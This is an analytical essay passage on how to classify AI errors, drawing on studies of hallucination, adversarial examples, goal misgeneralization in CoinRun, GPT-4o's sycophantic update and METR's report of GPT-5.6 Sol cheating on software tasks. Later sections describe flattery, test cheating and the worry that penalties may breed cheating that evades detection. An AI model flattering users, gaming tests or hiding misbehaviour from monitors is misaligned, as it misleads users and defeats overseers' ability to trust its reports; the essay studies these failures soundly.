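The systems that run a model can also fail while its weights remain intact. In August 2025 Anthropic misconfigured some of the servers that ran Claude, and the model occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into its answers to English questions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to an error in the step that generates tokens. The affected copies did worse than other copies of the same model, which meets Floridi and colleagues' requirement that a dysfunctional item do worse than others of its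 type. They would probably still locate the fault in the servers rather than the model, which seems right.

### False answers

Most false answers come from undamaged models. Kalai and colleagues explain why by comparing generating statements with judging them. Suppose we give a model a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones of the kind in its training text and half random errors. The model classifies a statement as valid if it assigns it a probability above a certain threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that when the same model generates statements, its error rate satisfies

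err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err_IIV is the share of the mixture that the model classifies wrongly ("IIV" stands for "Is it valid?"), and |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. A model with a small δ is well calibrated in this respect.

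A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the model classifies 20% of the mixture wrongly and δ is 0.01, its error rate is at least 0.40 − 0.005 − 0.01, or about 38%.

Pre-training tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would lower the prediction loss, and gradient descent would normally find such a change. A pre-trained model that never invented birthdays would therefore be badly calibrated, and more training on the same loss would tend to make it start inventing them. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a simpler result of this kind, without questions or the reply "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Judged by the training objective, then, an invented birthday is an expected result of predicting text well.

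These results don't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator, could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Later training could teach a language model to reply "I don't know" too, but the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark each answer only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance, which rewards guessing.

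Kalai and colleagues propose that each question include a confidence threshold *t* and that a wrong answer lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer. With a threshold of 0.75, it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. With a threshold of 0.9, it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should reply "I don't know" and score zero.

If developers choose among models using tests that score answers only as right or wrong, the chosen model's tendency to guess survives because some earlier guesses were right. A guess then has the function of getting the right answer, and a wrong guess fails to perform it. But the tendency isn't defective, just as a bird isn't defective because most of its displays fail to draw predators from the nest. OpenAI prefers no answer to a wrong one, so by the developer's intent a wrong guess is a failure even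 though the tendency to guess is working as selected.

ChatGPT's invented meaning for "PGGB" may be a guess of this kind, or it may come from a part that marks names as familiar and wrongly marked this one. If competition during training gave this part the function of marking names the model can recall facts about, we could test it on other names. If it still distinguishes Einstein from a made-up physicist, it is probably sound, and the unusual string triggered it much as a pellet triggers a frog's signal. If it marks every string as familiar, it is malfunctioning.

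### Is it all bullshit?

Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that ChatGPT has not failed at anything when its answer is false, because it never tries to represent the world. It recommends calling the output "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for its truth. The term therefore applies to ChatGPT's true answers as well as its false ones.

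Defenders of this view make a weaker claim, that the model is indifferent to truth, and a stronger one, that it also misleads people about what it is doing. They argue that the weaker claim holds whether or not the model has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and if it has some, it intends only to be convincing. They support the stronger claim by comparing training to artificial selection and saying that the model's function is to imitate human speech.

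The argument for the weaker claim shows little about malfunction. A heart can malfunction by failing to pump blood, even though it doesn't care about blood. A model that cares about nothing could likewise have the function of answering truthfully.

The appeal to function is more serious, but it fits pre-training better than the later stages of training. When automatic checks reward correct programs, or raters look up the facts, training rewards more than sounding human. The charge is fairest where raters can't tell a true answer from a plausible but false one, since training then rewards both equally. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge calls for concepts that identify specific kinds of bad output instead of a blanket moral judgement. This seems right, because inventing a birthday is a different kind of error from repeating a common mistake in the training text.

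### Traces of pre-training

Pre-training can also affect tasks that require no factual knowledge. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The rule is the same for every sentence, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

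The size of the shift mattered too. GPT-4 correctly produced "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the sentence had a shift of 13, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the same sentence had a shift of 12. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common in internet text than a shift of 12.

McCoy and colleagues compare such errors to human back pain, which some biologists attribute to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. The comparison suggests that GPT-4 was sound but operating outside its Normal conditions. The more likely reading of ordinary text is usually correct, so a part that favours likely words helps with prediction, and it presumably did the same thing here. The answer was still a failure by the standard of what the developers intended. But McCoy and colleagues deliberately left later training out of their analysis,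 so they show how pre-training influenced GPT-4 but do not establish what the finished model was for.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 the same researchers tested o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the right answer was a likely piece of text.

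Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, extends this reasoning to prejudice. He considers three statements about nurses, at least in America: they are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means, while the other two merely happen to be true. Using blue clothes to guess who is a nurse is harmless, but at a party it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the statistics supported it. Resnik argues that pre-training cannot separate these cases, because all three appear in the text only as patterns in how words occur together. He writes that models that pick up biases in this way are doing "what they were meant to do," so he does not consider it a bug.

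The phrase "meant to do" blurs the distinction between the training objective and developer intent. Pre-training favours whatever helps to predict the text, including its stereotypes. A stereotyped continuation may therefore succeed by the training objective but fail by the intentions of developers, who generally don't want their chatbots to make prejudiced assumptions about people.

Resnik doubts that later training can remove a model's prejudices. Preference tuning usually keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, so it may preserve them. He cites evidence that models which produce positive stereotypes about African Americans when asked directly can still be prejudiced against their dialect. A part of the model that carries such a prejudice could still have the function of helping to predict text.

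However, Resnik admits that he has not proved that models fail to make the relevant distinctions. People discuss stereotypes as stereotypes, and they would find "a nurse who has never worked in healthcare" much odder than "a nurse who never wears blue". A network that tracked these differences would predict text better. The claim that pre-training rewards some harmful biases is therefore more certain than the claim that no language model can avoid them.

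### Correlated cues

Someone can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that people see no difference, yet a neural network will confidently classify it as a cat. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks misclassify these pictures by relying on real patterns that people don't notice.

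If each picture *x* has a label *y* of +1 or −1, a feature *f* is useful when the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive, and *robustly* useful when that average stays positive even after someone makes the most damaging small change to each picture. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize it for using them.

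To test this, they altered each training picture slightly so that an existing network placed it in a randomly chosen category, then labelled it with that category. To a person, the pictures would have looked mislabelled, with dogs called ships and frogs called lorries. But a new network trained only on these pictures classified about 63% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten categories. The visible content of the training pictures did not predict their labels, so the network must have learned from the faint features.

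A part of the network that detects a faint pattern usually found with cats is useful in training. When someone adds that pattern to a picture of a dog, the part responds as it always has. On Neander's view, the part makes no error if its function is to detect the pattern. On Millikan's view, it fails if its function is to detect cats, but only because the pattern is present without a cat. The part is not defective on either view. The developers presumably wanted the network to rely on what people can see, but they rewarded it only for accuracy.

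Later work limited the original claim. In a discussion of it published in 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful, and concluded that some adversarial examples are just bugs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that the faint features were of little use to networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. A network may therefore be sensitive to some changes merely because of how its weights turned out. This sensitivity never helped the network, so it has no selected-effect function, although the classifier as a whole still fails when someone exploits the sensitivity.

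A similar problem arises with agents. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the wall, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. This was much less common when they placed the coin at random in even a few per cent of the training levels.

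The function of the agent's behaviour could be to reach the coin or to reach the wall. In training the agent always did both, but it earned its reward by touching the coin. Running right would have earned just as much without the wall, but nothing without the coin. As in Sober's toy, this suggests selection *for* reaching the coin. Shea's theory supports the same answer, since feedback stabilised getting the coin and the agent did so robustly across many levels.

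The agent fails to perform its function when it runs past the coin, but it is not malfunctioning in the narrow sense, because it still gets the coin when we put the coin back at the right-hand end. A follower of Neander might add that the part that steers the agent has the function of detecting which way is right, and that this part performs its function while the agent as a whole fails.

### What the agent pursues

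We can't infer the agent's goal, if it has one, from its function. Its behaviour suggests that its goal is to reach the wall, or simply to move right. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the objective used to select a system in training from the objective the trained system pursues. The two may produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues say that a system has its own objective in this sense only if it searches through possible plans or actions for ones that score well by that objective. We needn't suppose that the CoinRun agent does this, because a habit of running right would explain its behaviour.

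The agent also doesn't necessarily want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the resulting agent need not care about reward or even represent it. Similarly, natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, but hungry people want food. Turner doesn't claim that an agent could never come to pursue reward.

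Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) later found similar behaviour in a language model, which they described in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*. They gave the model examples in which it had to ask for the values of unknown letters before working out a sum. Given a sum with no letters, it sometimes asked a needless question such as "What's 6?" Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, reported an agent that could get the coin in the new levels without new reward information. This kind of failure is therefore avoidable even when a system learns from correlated cues, though the original training did nothing to prevent it.

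### Behaviour that training rewarded

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its test scores looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

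The flattery was probably a success by the objective used in training, since people tend to approve of agreeable answers. If it also helped the update do well in the trial, it helps to explain why OpenAI released that version and made so many copies of it. There is then a good case that the model was selected for flattery. OpenAI had not wanted flattery, so this is another case of doing the wrong job well. The diagnosis is OpenAI's own, though, and someone would have to repeat the training without the new reward to confirm it.

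Cheating on tests is harder to classify. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate how long a software task would take a skilled person if OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete it half the time. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It says the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

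The result depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. If they were failures, the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If they were successes, it was over 270 hours. When METR discarded them, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that it did not change its conclusions in response.)

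We can count the cheating attempts as failures by the task setters' intentions or as successes by their scores, but neither count shows what the model's training favoured. If its training included automatic checks that a model could pass by cheating, then training may have rewarded cheating, and the model is doing the wrong job well. If its training never rewarded cheating, the model may be using a general skill at passing tests outside that skill's Normal conditions. METR's results give us no reason to suspect a damaged part, since cheating successfully can take considerable competence.

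Training a model not to cheat can create another pair of correlated cues, because a penalty for *detected* cheating favours both models that don't cheat and models that cheat without being caught. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model might have learned to evade detection. Its developers would see fewer errors, but its hidden cheating could be what the penalty had favoured.

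### The verdicts

The table is based on the assumption that the part responsible for each error has a selected-effect function, which would need separate evidence. "Sound" means that the part has no defect, even if it doesn't produce its usual effect.

| Error | Training objective | Responsible part | Developer intent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from corrupted weights | Fails | Fails even in Normal conditions | Fails | Malfunction |
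| Corruption that happens to stop a model from guessing | Probably fails | Fails even in Normal conditions | Succeeds | Malfunction, but a welcome one |
| Birthday invented after pre-training | Succeeds as well as the text allows | Sound | Fails if the model is meant to inform people | Wrong job done well |
| Wrong guess favoured by right-or-wrong tests | Guessing succeeds on average | Sound | Fails | Wrong job done well |
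| "PGGB" marked as a familiar name | Depends on the stage of training | Sound if it still distinguishes other names | Fails | Outside Normal conditions, or malfunction if every name seems familiar |
| Unlikely sentence decoded wrongly | Favours likely words in pre-training | Sound | Fails | Outside Normal conditions |
| Harmful stereotype | Often succeeds in pre-training | Sound | Fails | Wrong job done well |
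| Adversarial picture | Fails on the altered picture | Sound, if it detects a useful feature | Fails | Outside Normal conditions |
| CoinRun agent that runs past the coin | Fails to earn the reward | Sound | Fails | Outside Normal conditions |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Probably succeeds | Sound | Fails | Wrong job done well |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating | Unknown | Probably sound | Fails | Wrong job done well if training rewarded it, otherwise perhaps outside Normal conditions |
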